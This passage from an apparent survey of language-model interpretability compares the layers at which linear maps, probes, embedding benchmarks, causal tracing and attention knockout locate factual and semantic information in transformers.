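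Hernandez and colleagues propose a "mode switch" in later layers, where the vector at a token stops describing that token and instead predicts the next one. They tested this by deleting the words "plays the sport of", so that the prompt read "LeBron James basketball, Roger Federer tennis, Lionel Messi". The sport was now the next word, and faithfulness kept improving up to the top layer.

That result is weaker support than it looks, because removing the relation's words makes the last subject token the final position. At the last layer, s and o are then the same vector, and the map only has to copy it. The original fall could also have another cause. Once attention has copied the subject's attributes to the final position, changing s no longer changes o, so the derivatives in W shrink towards zero and only the map's constant term remains. Faithfulness would then collapse even if the sport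 were still perfectly readable at "Messi". A probe trained directly on s does not depend on these derivatives, so it can distinguish the two explanations.

The best layers for editing come earlier. Hernandez and colleagues chose each relation's layer by its causality score. In GPT-J, the median choice was layer 6, 22% of the way through the model, and none was later than layer 11. They note that an edit at one layer leaves the original subject in place at all earlier layers, where attention may already have used it.

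### Turning the map into concept directions

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used the inverted map to build classifiers. They treat a relation together with one object, such as "located in France", as a concept. To find its direction, they take the object's vector o from several prompts, compute

v = W† (o − b)

where W† is the inverse restricted to the strongest directions, then average the results and scale them to length 1. A city's vector should have a larger product with the direction for its own country than with that for any other. Chanin and colleagues call v a linear relational concept.

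In Llama 2 7B, these directions picked the right object for 81% of subjects, compared with 73% for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, trained on the same activations. Swapping one concept's direction for another's changed the model's preferred answer in 78% of cases, compared with 69% for the classifier's directions. The accuracy advantage is less certain in GPT-J. Averaged over relations, accuracy was 81% for these directions and 75% for the classifier, but when every test item counted equally, the classifier did better on two of five random splits.

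Chanin and colleagues had to leave out one-to-one relations such as capitals, because only one country has Paris as its capital, which leaves no other subject to test the direction on. For reasons they could not explain, when they derived the map from a single example, using a city in France gave a "located in France" direction with 31% accuracy, while using a city in another country gave 69%.

Reading the subject at later layers improved accuracy up to layer 19 of 32 (61% relative depth), but edits worked best with directions from earlier layers. Leftover information about the original subject can't explain why earlier directions worked better, because each edit was applied at every layer at once.

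### Trained probes and a theory of stacked attributes

How could a single vector hold a person's birthplace, occupation and language in a form that linear maps can read? Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, answer this for a one-layer transformer that must memorize one object for each of N subjects and R relations. In their construction every possible object has a code of 6 log₂ N entries, each +1 or −1. The subject's vector is a stack of R such codes, one block per relation. The relation's token supplies the number of the block to read, and the MLP sublayer blanks out all the others. For an entry v, it computes

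ReLU(v − f) − ReLU(−v − f)

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and f is 0 in the requested block and at least 2 elsewhere. With f = 0, an entry of 1 gives 1 − 0 = 1 and an entry of −1 gives 0 − 1 = −1, so the code passes through. With f = 2 or more, both terms are zero.

For N subjects and R relations, each subject vector needs 6R log₂ N + 1 entries. With 4,096 subjects and 8 relations, this is 6 × 8 × 12 + 1 = 577, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 48. The facts still take up space, but in the table of subject vectors instead of the MLP's weights. A linear map can recover one attribute by picking out one block of the vector, which would explain why linear relational embeddings exist.

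Small trained models behaved much as the theory predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues could read each attribute from the subject vectors almost perfectly with a linear map. They then froze the MLP and wrote new subject vectors for new random facts. The model recalled many of these facts without retraining, because the MLP had learned to select an attribute from whatever the subject vector contained.

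The MLP sublayers in large models build up a subject's attributes gradually over many layers, so the theory doesn't specify the layer by which the stack should be complete. Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes at layers throughout five models, using 4,610 subjects and 42 relations that Claude had compiled, and tested them on held-out subjects. Each probe maps the subject's vector to the output matrix row for the answer's first token. The scores below average the reciprocal of the correct token's rank in the whole vocabulary, so a token scores 1 if it ranks first, 0.5 if second, and 0.33 if third.

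| | Layer 0 | Best layer | Relative depth of the best layer, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 | 30% to 100% |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 | 75% to 100% |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 | 100% in all five |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 | 25% to 100% |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 | 40% to 100% |

Ravfogel and colleagues place the best layer roughly 50% to 80% of the way up the stack. However, it falls in that range for only 4 of their 25 combinations of model and category, and it is the last layer for 11. The curves flatten in the upper layers, so small differences determine which layer scores highest.

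A second test used T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to facts in Wikidata, and kept only facts that each model knew. In Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, the probes ranked the right token first for 53% to 55% of facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy peaked about 75% of the way through the layers in all three models and fell slightly at the end of the stack. This agreement may be partly an artefact, because every best layer listed for a single relation is at exactly 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the stack, which suggests that only these depths were tested. If so, the true peak could be anywhere between 50% and 100%.

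If the late fall in GPT-J came from upper layers erasing a subject's attributes, trained probes should fail in those layers too, but in these models they lose almost no accuracy. The mode switch may still happen in a mild form. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on the same facts, and probes ranked the right token first for 71% of facts before the layer and 52% after it. They point out that training at the subject's position rewards predicting the next word of the sentence rather than the answer.

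### Two measures that can disagree

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) extended the idea from facts about entities to questions about whole sentences. The sentence serves as the subject, and a question such as "What is the tense?" serves as the relation. They recorded the model's probabilities for "past", "present" and "future" when given the question, then trained a linear probe to predict those probabilities from the sentence alone.

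One of their measures is an F1 score for whether the probe's top answer matches the model's. The other is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares all the probabilities:

KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

where p(y) is the model's probability for answer y and q(y) the probe's. Zero means a perfect match. Suppose the model gives "past" 0.6 and "present" 0.4, and the probe gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The top answers agree, so F1 counts a success, but the divergence is about 1.2. If the model is split 0.51 to 0.49 and the probe 0.49 to 0.51, F1 counts a failure although the divergence is below 0.001.

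The difference is clear at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, halfway through the model. Valer and colleagues compared their probe with a support vector machine trained only on the model's top answers, and with a probe trained on vectors shuffled among sentences.

| | Language | Tense | Subjectivity | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, probe trained on probabilities | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| F1, support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
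| KL, probe trained on probabilities | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| KL, support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| KL, shuffled vectors | 2.04 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For tense, the support vector machine's top answer almost always matched the model's, but its probabilities were further from the model's than those of a probe trained on shuffled vectors.

Measured by F1, Llama's answers about language and tense were already easy to predict from the early layers, while its answers about subjectivity and truth became easiest to predict in the middle layers. The divergence improved noticeably in the middle layers for all four and often rose again near the top, with little effect on F1. On subjectivity, the probe was predicting answers that were often wrong, since Llama's answers scored 0.63 against the human labels, no better than always choosing the more common label.

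Gemma 2 2B's F1 scores followed a similar pattern, except on subjectivity, where the model gave nearly the same answer to every sentence and the probe had little to predict. Its KL divergences were much higher than Llama's, at 2.19 for language and 0.42 for truth at layer 13 of 26, and they rose further in the last layers. Gemma also tends to put almost all its probability on one answer, so a wrong prediction by the probe greatly increases the divergence. Part of the contrast with Llama may therefore reflect how confidently Gemma answers rather than how linear its vectors are. For truth, Gemma's F1 scores also shifted with the answer words ("True/False", "Valid/Invalid" or "Yes/No"), most of all in early layers, while Llama's hardly changed.

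### Predicting which relations are decodable

A linear map works for capitals but fails for fathers. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) reports that Merullo et al. (2025) traced part of this variation to how often subject and object appear together in the training data, with more frequent pairings giving more faithful maps. Rohweder and colleagues hypothesize that decodability depends mainly on the subject's vector. If the vector for "France" already makes "Paris" prominent before anyone asks about capitals, a linear map for capitals should work.

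To test this they built an "entity lens" that never sees the relation. They put the subject into the neutral prompt "… is known for" and compute

lens(s) = average of Jᵢ (s − sᵢ)

where the sᵢ are other subjects of the same type, such as other countries, and Jᵢ is the Jacobian at each. The output matrix turns the result into a ranking of tokens. They then look up the rank of the answer that the model gives when someone does ask about the capital.

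Across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the lens's typical ranking of the answers had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the linear maps. Controlling for how many subjects share an object and how frequent the answer tokens are raised the correlation to 0.78. In six other models it ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

With only 26 to 28 relations, small choices can change the correlation substantially. In OLMo, two relations about years had spurious perfect scores because the tokenizer separates the space from the digits. Leaving this error in would have lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.42. In Qwen3 8B, the correlation varied between 0.24 and 0.73 depending on how the neutral prompt was worded. The plain logit lens predicted faithfulness better than the entity lens in three of the seven models, though the logit lens failed badly in OLMo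 and Pythia.

The lens also predicts poorly how well the maps work for relations with very few or very many possible answers. People are not "known for" their gender, but a map can still do well on that relation because it only has to choose between two answers. Maps for parents and CEOs did worse than the lens predicted. Within a single relation, the lens results correlated only weakly with which facts the map got right (a median correlation of 0.24). Some of those facts were poor tests because many answers shared the same first token. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to which university they attended began with the token "University".

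An experiment on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city supports the hypothesis more directly. The linear map for capitals gave the right answer for 12 of them. When Rohweder and colleagues kept that map's constant but took the subject's part, W s, from the map for largest cities, they again got 12 correct capitals. The constant alone gave none. In this case, at least, the constant carries the relation, and W s carries information about the country that is much the same whichever question follows.

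The lens was read at layer 17, roughly halfway up the model. That layer was also the best of the six tested for 15 of the 28 linear maps.

### Why the peak is often later than for word relations

The maps and probes for facts often work best between the middle and the top, whereas the signal for WordNet relations was spread through most layers and the one for word senses in Llama 2 peaked early. This is likely in part because the methods have different targets. A relation classifier learns its own weights for each label, so it can use whatever format a layer has. Ravfogel and colleagues' probes have to match the direction of a particular output word, and vectors generally get closer to the output format in higher layers. Consistent with this, Chanin and colleagues' accuracy rose from 74% to 81% when they took the object's vector from layer 21 instead of the last layer and averaged over all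 its tokens instead of using only the first.

Another reason is the kind of fact being probed. A sentence's tense is visible in its words, but the model has to retrieve Lionel Messi's nationality or the Space Needle's city from its weights, which takes some layers. None of these studies separated the two reasons by training both label classifiers and output-word probes on the same facts. The probe's target cannot be the only reason, because in Llama 3.1 8B the output-word probes did best at 25% relative depth for programming languages and at the last layer for buildings.

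## Text-embedding benchmarks run on every layer

The probes for facts read the vector at one token, usually the last one in the subject's name. Search engines need a single vector for a whole text, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. Any layer of a language model can supply one. Two large studies compared the layers, and both found the best embeddings before the last layer, but the size of the improvement over the last layer differed between them.

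### From token vectors to a score

The usual way to turn a layer's token vectors into an embedding is mean pooling, which averages the vectors h₁ to hₙ of a text's n tokens:

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Another option is to keep only the last token's vector, since in a left-to-right model no other token can draw on the whole text.

Massive activations can distort the average. They often occur at the special token that many tokenizers put at the start of every text. Suppose one entry of the vector is 1,000 at the start token and about 1 everywhere else. That entry's average is then about 101 for a text of 10 tokens and 51 for a text of 20. Because the start token has nothing before it, its vector is the same in every text, so the largest number in the embedding mostly reflects the text's length. Masking avoids this by leaving special tokens out of the average.

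The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) is a public collection of tests for embeddings. Its classification tasks train a logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs probabilities, on 8 to 16 labelled texts per class and test it on new ones. The benchmark repeats this ten times with different training texts. Most other tasks compare embeddings without training anything. For example, a similarity task checks whether the cosine similarity of two sentences' embeddings agrees with human ratings, and a clustering task checks whether texts on the same topic lie close together.

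A trained classifier can ignore parts of a vector by giving them a weight of zero, but cosine similarity includes every entry. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If both gain a third entry of 10, their similarity rises to 0.99, although the difference between them is unchanged.

These tasks test topic, sentiment and similarity, so they give only indirect evidence about entities and relations. An embedding can place a text about the Space Needle near other texts on architecture without indicating which city the tower is in. Averaging also mixes the vector for the last subject token with the vectors for all the other tokens.

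### Some earlier layer almost always beats the last

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, ran 32 English MTEB tasks on every layer of several kinds of model. Pythia and Llama 3 are ordinary left-to-right transformers. BERT and the LLM2Vec models use context from both directions. Other researchers made the LLM2Vec models by retraining language models such as Llama 3 to produce embeddings. Mamba is a state-space model rather than a transformer, and carries a running summary of the text from token to token instead of using attention.

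On nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The pattern held across every architecture tested, so attention cannot be its only cause.

As with the relation probes, part of the advantage comes from choosing the best layer after seeing the scores. Noise is unlikely to explain a 16% gain averaged over many tasks, but it could explain some of a 2% gain.

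Choosing the layer without using the labels makes the test fairer. Skean and colleagues did this for Pythia-410M by garbling each text in two ways and measuring how well each layer's embeddings matched the two copies to each other. The layer they chose beat the last layer by 3% on average. In the slides for a July 2025 talk, they report gains of 5% to 10% from another label-free rule, which picks the layer with the lowest matrix entropy (a measure of how far the token vectors are compressed). They advise testing layers between 20% and 70% of the way through the model.

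### The gain depends on where in the layer one reads

Odonnat and colleagues tested nine newer models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. They averaged the token vectors, excluding special tokens, and read each layer at eight points instead of one. Across the models' 284 layers, this took 54,528 probing runs (284 × 8 × 24).

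The two most important of the eight points here are the residual stream at the end of the layer and the output of the second normalisation. Each sublayer works on a rescaled copy of the residual stream, and the second normalisation produces the MLP sublayer's copy after attention has added its output to the stream.

The table gives the average accuracy from the residual stream at the last layer, and the change in percentage points from reading at 60% relative depth instead.

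| Model | Last layer, residual stream | 60% depth, residual stream | 60% depth, second normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5% | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6% | +0.1 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | +0.7 | +3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.6% | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.9% | +0.8 | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1% | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | +0.8 | +2.3 |
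| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | +1.0 | +2.6 |

Moving to 60% depth within the residual stream gains only half a point on average, while using the output of the second normalisation there gains 2.4 points. The normalised vectors worked best at about 70% depth in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

Odonnat and colleagues chose 60% because it was the average best depth for these same models and tasks, so the 2.4-point gain may be slightly optimistic for new ones. The choice of depth matters little, though. Picking the best layer and reading point for each model would gain 2.9 points, and the fixed rule recovers 86% of that. Picking only the best layer of the residual stream recovers 39%, or roughly one point.

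A gain of two or three points is useful in practice. With the fixed rule, Gemma 3 12B averaged 64.2%, almost the same as EmbeddingGemma (64.4%), which Google derived from Gemma 3 to produce embeddings. But the best dedicated model in the comparison, Gemini Embedding, averaged 71.6%.

### Sentiment gains more than topic

The effect varied much more between tasks than the averages suggest. In the residual stream, the change in accuracy from moving to 60% depth ranged from −5.4 points on Italian legal rulings to +8.9 on Polish reviews. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.8 points on the eight sentiment tasks but fell by 1.2 on the ten tasks about a text's topic. With the second normalisation, it rose by 5.3 points on the sentiment tasks and 1.3 on the topic tasks.

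One possible reason is that the topic of a news story shows in its vocabulary, and the last layer must represent vocabulary to predict the next word. Whether a review is favourable depends more on how the words combine. The experiments do not test this explanation, and the grouping mixes languages and sample sizes.

DBpedia is the closest of the 24 tasks to a test of entities. The classifier sorts encyclopaedia entries by the kind of thing they describe, such as a company, an athlete or a building. The results give little support to the idea that the middle layers carry the strongest signal. Average accuracy was 91.3% at the last layer, 89.2% in the residual stream at 60% depth and 91.8% at the second normalisation. Model families also differed, with Llama 3 scoring higher at 60% depth than at the last layer and Qwen3 scoring lower at both of the other reading points. Since the entry describes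 the entity, a model can do well without recalling any facts from its weights.

### Why the two studies found such different gains

The fairest comparison is between the best layers of the residual stream, since Skean and colleagues treated each layer as a single unit. On that measure, they found average gains of 2% to 16% and Odonnat and colleagues found roughly one point. The studies differ in several ways at once:

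| | Skean and colleagues | Odonnat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 classification, 9 similarity, 6 clustering, 4 reranking, 3 pair classification | 24 classification |
| Languages | English | 31 languages |
| Pooling | not specified | mean of all tokens except special ones |
| Models | Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT, LLM2Vec | Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 3 |

The mix of tasks is the most plausible reason. In the earlier study, 22 of the 32 tasks are scored by comparing or grouping embeddings, without a trained classifier. If the last layer gives all its vectors a large shared component, as in the example with the third entry of 10, scores on those tasks will fall much more than classification scores. This is conjecture, because the averages over all 32 tasks do not show whether the ten classification tasks gained less. The later study's task-by-task results do show that the mix matters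 within classification, since a benchmark made up only of its sentiment tasks would have shown a gain several times as large.

Four of the 24 tasks are in English, and on these the residual stream scored an average of 0.7 points lower at 60% depth than at the last layer. This is a rough check, but it suggests that the many languages are unlikely to be the reason the gains were small.

Neither study compared pooling methods, so the effect of pooling is also conjecture. Keeping only the last token's vector could plausibly widen the gap between layers, because in the top layers that vector is specialised for predicting the next word, and averaging over the whole text weakens this specialisation.

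The effect of masking is also untested. If the earlier study left the start token in the average, this probably reduced its gains, which were still large. In many models the massive activations persist through the middle layers and shrink near the end, so including the start token should hurt the middle layers most and make their advantage look smaller.

Nothing in the results suggests that the newer models simply have better last layers. Within each of the three families, the gain from reading the second normalisation at 60% depth grows with model size. The gain is also largest in Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, three times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model. A proper test would run old and new models on the same tasks with the same pooling. Llama 3 appears in both studies, but under different conditions.

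### How normalisation can make the same information easier to read

The second normalisation has no access to anything beyond the residual stream it rescales. For a vector x with d entries, it computes (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero)

yᵢ = gᵢ xᵢ / r, where r = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

Dividing by r gives every token's vector the same typical size, and the learned factors gᵢ then enlarge some entries and shrink others. Neither step can add information to a token's vector, yet the second normalisation was the best reading point in eight of the nine models, better than the unnormalised stream it is computed from. In the ninth, Gemma 3 4B, the best point was the first step of the MLP sublayer, which takes the normalised vector as input.

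One way this could help is by giving every token equal weight in the average. For example, if a text has three tokens with the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 10), where the first entry reflects sentiment and the second is irrelevant, their average is (0.67, 3.33). The irrelevant entry is larger because of one long vector. With every gᵢ set to 1, normalising first turns the vectors into (1.41, 0), (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41). Their average is (0.94, 0.47), so the sentiment entry is now larger.

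This may partly explain why Qwen3 benefits so much. Its tokenizer adds no start token, so there is none to mask, and any massive activations on the first word stay in the average unless normalisation shrinks them.

Normalisation could also help the classifier. MTEB's logistic regression includes a penalty proportional to the sum of its squared weights, which discourages very large weights. If sentiment shifts an entry by 1, a weight of 2 moves the classifier's score by 2 and adds 4 to the sum. If sentiment shifts the entry by only 0.1, the same effect requires a weight of 20, which adds 400. The classifier will make less use of the smaller shift, even though it carries the same information. The benchmark also stops training after 100 steps, which may be too few when some entries are far larger than others.

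Odonnat and colleagues did not test either explanation on language models. In their experiments on image models, they rescaled every entry of the embedding to the same spread before training the classifier, and the second normalisation was the best reading point in only 9.3% of 270 combinations of model and dataset. This fits the idea that its advantage in language comes partly from scale, though the models and tasks were also different. Rescaling the language embeddings would help to separate the two explanations. It would remove the advantage for the classifier, but because it happens after averaging, it could not restore information from tokens that a large vector had already outweighed.

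The scale of the activations can also distort a curve of accuracy against depth. Llama 3.2 1B is the only model whose residual stream did worse at 60% depth than at the last layer, and most of the drop comes from a single task, sorting 80 news texts in Siswati by topic. Accuracy on that task was 70.8% at the last layer and 51.6% at 60% depth. The layer at 60% depth still carried information about the topic, since accuracy was 74.4% at its second normalisation, one sublayer earlier.

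## Tracing where a recalled fact takes effect

Probes and linear maps can recover a subject's attributes at many depths, but the model may not use the information there. To learn where the information affects the answer, researchers damage or block part of the computation and measure how the answer's probability changes. Meng and colleagues founded this line of work on factual recall when they introduced causal tracing.

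### Three runs of the same prompt

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run, the researcher records the model's activations on the unaltered prompt. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, which obscures which building the prompt is about. The restored run uses the same noise, but the researcher replaces the vector at one layer and one token with the vector from the clean run. The remaining layers then compute as usual from this mixture of clean and corrupted vectors.

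If P is the probability of the right answer, the three runs give two differences:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect is the damage done by the noise, and the indirect effect is how much of it one vector repairs. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, divide the indirect effect by the total effect, so that 0 means no repair and 1 means full repair. In their trace of the Space Needle prompt, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. Suppose that restoring one vector raises it to 0.60 (an assumed figure). The fractional effect is then

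(0.60 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.599 / 0.922 = 0.65

Repeating the restored run for every layer and token produces a map of where clean information can rescue the answer.

### The peak at the last subject token

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise lowered the right answer's average probability from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect they report as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector helped most at the final position in the last layers, as expected, and at the last subject token. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15 of 48, nearly half of the total. (An appendix gives a figure for the same peak that works out to only 6.5 points.) Layer 15 is 31% of the way through the model, so this well-known "middle-layer" result is near the lower edge of the middle layers.

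The vector restored at layer 15 contains everything that the layers up to that point have written at the token, so the peak there does not mean that layer 15 stores the facts. As in the invented 12-layer model, the peak probably arises because the vector has by then gathered much information about the subject that has not yet reached the final position.

Individual facts also differ from the average. Restoring the last subject token raised the probability by 11.0 points at the best layer for each fact, compared with 8.7 points at the best single layer for all facts. Hase and colleagues traced the MLP outputs for 652 facts in GPT-J and found many peaks at layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20 of 28. The most important token also varies. GPT-2 XL identified the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player" from "Windows", while the word "Electric" hardly mattered for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric".

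### Separating the MLP sublayers from attention

Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the sublayers instead of the whole vector. Restoring a single sublayer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the MLP outputs and 1.6 points for the attention outputs. The MLP effect was largest when they restored layers 13 to 22. Attention mattered more at the final position, where its effect peaked around layer 32.

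A further test restores a clean vector at the last subject token as before, but holds all MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. The clean vector can then influence the answer only through attention and the residual stream. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect in this test, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that a low-layer vector identifies the subject, and that the MLP sublayers above it add the attributes already present in higher-layer vectors.

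A vector restored at layer 3 has many more corrupted MLP outputs added to it than one restored at layer 30, and this accumulated noise could account for some of the loss in the lowest layers. The same test with attention outputs partly controls for this because it freezes just as many layers. It showed no comparable change with depth.

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLP sublayers store facts. When such a sublayer receives a vector that identifies a subject, it adds some of the subject's properties, and attention in higher layers copies the accumulated result to the final position. They tested this by editing the weights of one MLP sublayer. Traces of GPT-J and the 44-layer GPT-NeoX looked similar, although attention in the first layers had a more visible role. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen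 models, early attention matters more than the MLP sublayers.

### How much the method shapes the peak

The noise is three times as large as the usual spread of token vectors, and nothing like it occurs in the model's training. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared it with a gentler corruption that swaps the subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored GPT-2 XL's MLP outputs at the last subject token. They found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a barely noticeable one with swapped subjects. Across different window sizes, the peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

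Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as hiding the subject. In a separate task, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence by choosing the correct name from two. Certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer) normally gave the correct name a weight of 0.58. After noise was added, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. When the names were swapped instead, the heads kept their usual pattern, with the names' roles reversed. On some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, however, swapping produced a sharper peak than noise did.

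Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several MLP layers together had a larger peak effect than restoring each one alone and adding up the results. The joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers may be doing something together that none does alone, or restoring a window may shut out more of the corrupted information. Either way, restoring ten layers together can show that a fifth of GPT-2 XL matters, but not which layer within it does. The 8.7-point peak does not have this problem because it came from restoring one vector.

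Even the importance of the last subject token depends on the measure. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at that token by the total effect at the tokens in the middle of the subject's name. With swapped subjects, the ratio was 4.33 when they measured the probability of the right answer, but 1.22 when they measured its score relative to the wrong answer's. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had a larger effect than the middle tokens by the first measure but a smaller one by the second.

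The components that patching finds also depend on which part of the prompt is corrupted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that patching between prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden finds the components that respond to which person is named, but not those that establish that the answer is a country. Causal tracing corrupts only the subject, so a component that responds only to "is in the city of" behaves the same in all three runs, and restoring it has no measurable effect.

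### Blocking the flow to the final position

Geva and colleagues studied how information moves between positions rather than where it can repair an answer. Their method, attention knockout, blocks attention between chosen positions and uses no noise. An attention sublayer scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Setting a score to minus infinity makes that token's weight zero. The researchers used this to stop the final position from attending to either the subject's tokens or the other tokens, which express the relation. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, moved the window up the stack, and recorded how much the answer's probability fell.

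Blocking the relation's tokens reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in the earlier layers. Blocking the subject's tokens reduced it by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle to upper layers. The final position therefore receives information about the relation first and the subject second. This order held even when the relation came before the subject in the prompt.

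The losses may understate how much the model relies on each source, because information about the subject can reach the final position before the blocked window or pass through the relation's tokens. Blocking several layers at once reduces the first kind of leakage but does not rule it out.

### From the subject's name to one attribute

To find out why the model retrieves information about the subject only in the upper layers, Geva and colleagues examined what the subject's vector contains at each depth. They applied the logit lens to the vector at the last subject token and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. They then measured the share of these tokens that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share is the attributes rate. If 20 of the 50 tokens for the Space Needle were words like "Seattle" and "tower" from such paragraphs, the rate would be 40%.

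At the last subject token, the rate rises layer by layer to nearly 50%, far above the rate at other positions. Part of the rise could occur because the vectors move closer to the output format in higher layers, which makes the logit lens more reliable there. Geva and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the lens already works well.

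They also tested which sublayers supply the attributes. Zeroing the MLP outputs at the last subject token in ten early layers reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs there reduced it by less than 30%. This supports the importance of MLP sublayers in recall, but places much of their contribution in earlier layers than Meng and colleagues had emphasised.

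The attributes rate counts anything related to the subject, but a prompt calls for one specific attribute. To find where the model selects that attribute, Geva and colleagues applied the output matrix to what each attention sublayer adds at the final position. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention sublayer's addition ranked the model's eventual answer first, compared with 31.3% for MLP sublayers. Blocking attention to the subject cut the 68.2% to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the other tokens cut it to 31.5%, so the selection depends on both.

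When an attention sublayer ranked the answer first, the answer's average rank in the subject's own vector was about 1,000 in a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, so attention was doing more than passing on the subject's most prominent attribute. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, an attention head's weights alone linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. Some factual knowledge thus seems to be in the attention sublayers, which appeared to have a minor role at the subject in the original causal traces.

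Together, these experiments suggest that recall happens in three steps. Early and middle MLP sublayers first add attributes of the Space Needle to the vector at "Needle". Attention carries the relation, "is in the city of", to the final position. Upper attention sublayers then use the relation to extract "Seattle" from the subject's vector.

### Adding up partial answers

Extraction is less selective than the three-step account implies. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They relied on the last vector in the residual stream being a sum. Apart from a rescaling step, the score for "Italy" is therefore also a sum, with one term for each attention head and each MLP sublayer. A head's output is itself a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so its term splits further into a part from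 the subject and a part from the relation.

Four kinds of component contribute to the answer. Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of its attributes, whether or not the prompt asks for them. Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLP sublayers at the final position also favour countries in general, without singling out the right one. Here is an invented example, leaving out the mixed heads:

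| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| MLP sublayers | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Italy is alone in first place only in the total, because only Italy is both a country and an attribute of the Colosseum. Chughtai and colleagues call this an additive mechanism. They compare it to a test for divisibility by 6 that gives a number one point if it is divisible by 2, adds another if it is divisible by 3, and then subtracts 1.5. Only multiples of 6 score above zero.

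The subject heads' mistakes are good evidence for this account. For the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still substantially raises the score of "basketball", which it would not do if it used the relation to pick out the right attribute. Some selection does occur, though, since the relation can change how strongly a subject head attends to the subject.

An additive mechanism makes it harder to say at which layer recall happens, because several components in different layers each supply part of the answer. Causal tracing also cannot detect any relation head that ignores the subject. The evidence is limited because the dataset was small and handwritten, and a prompt counted as correct if the answer was among the model's top ten tokens. The method also measures only a component's direct contribution to the score, not its indirect effect through later layers. Preliminary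 results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

### When a correct answer is not recall

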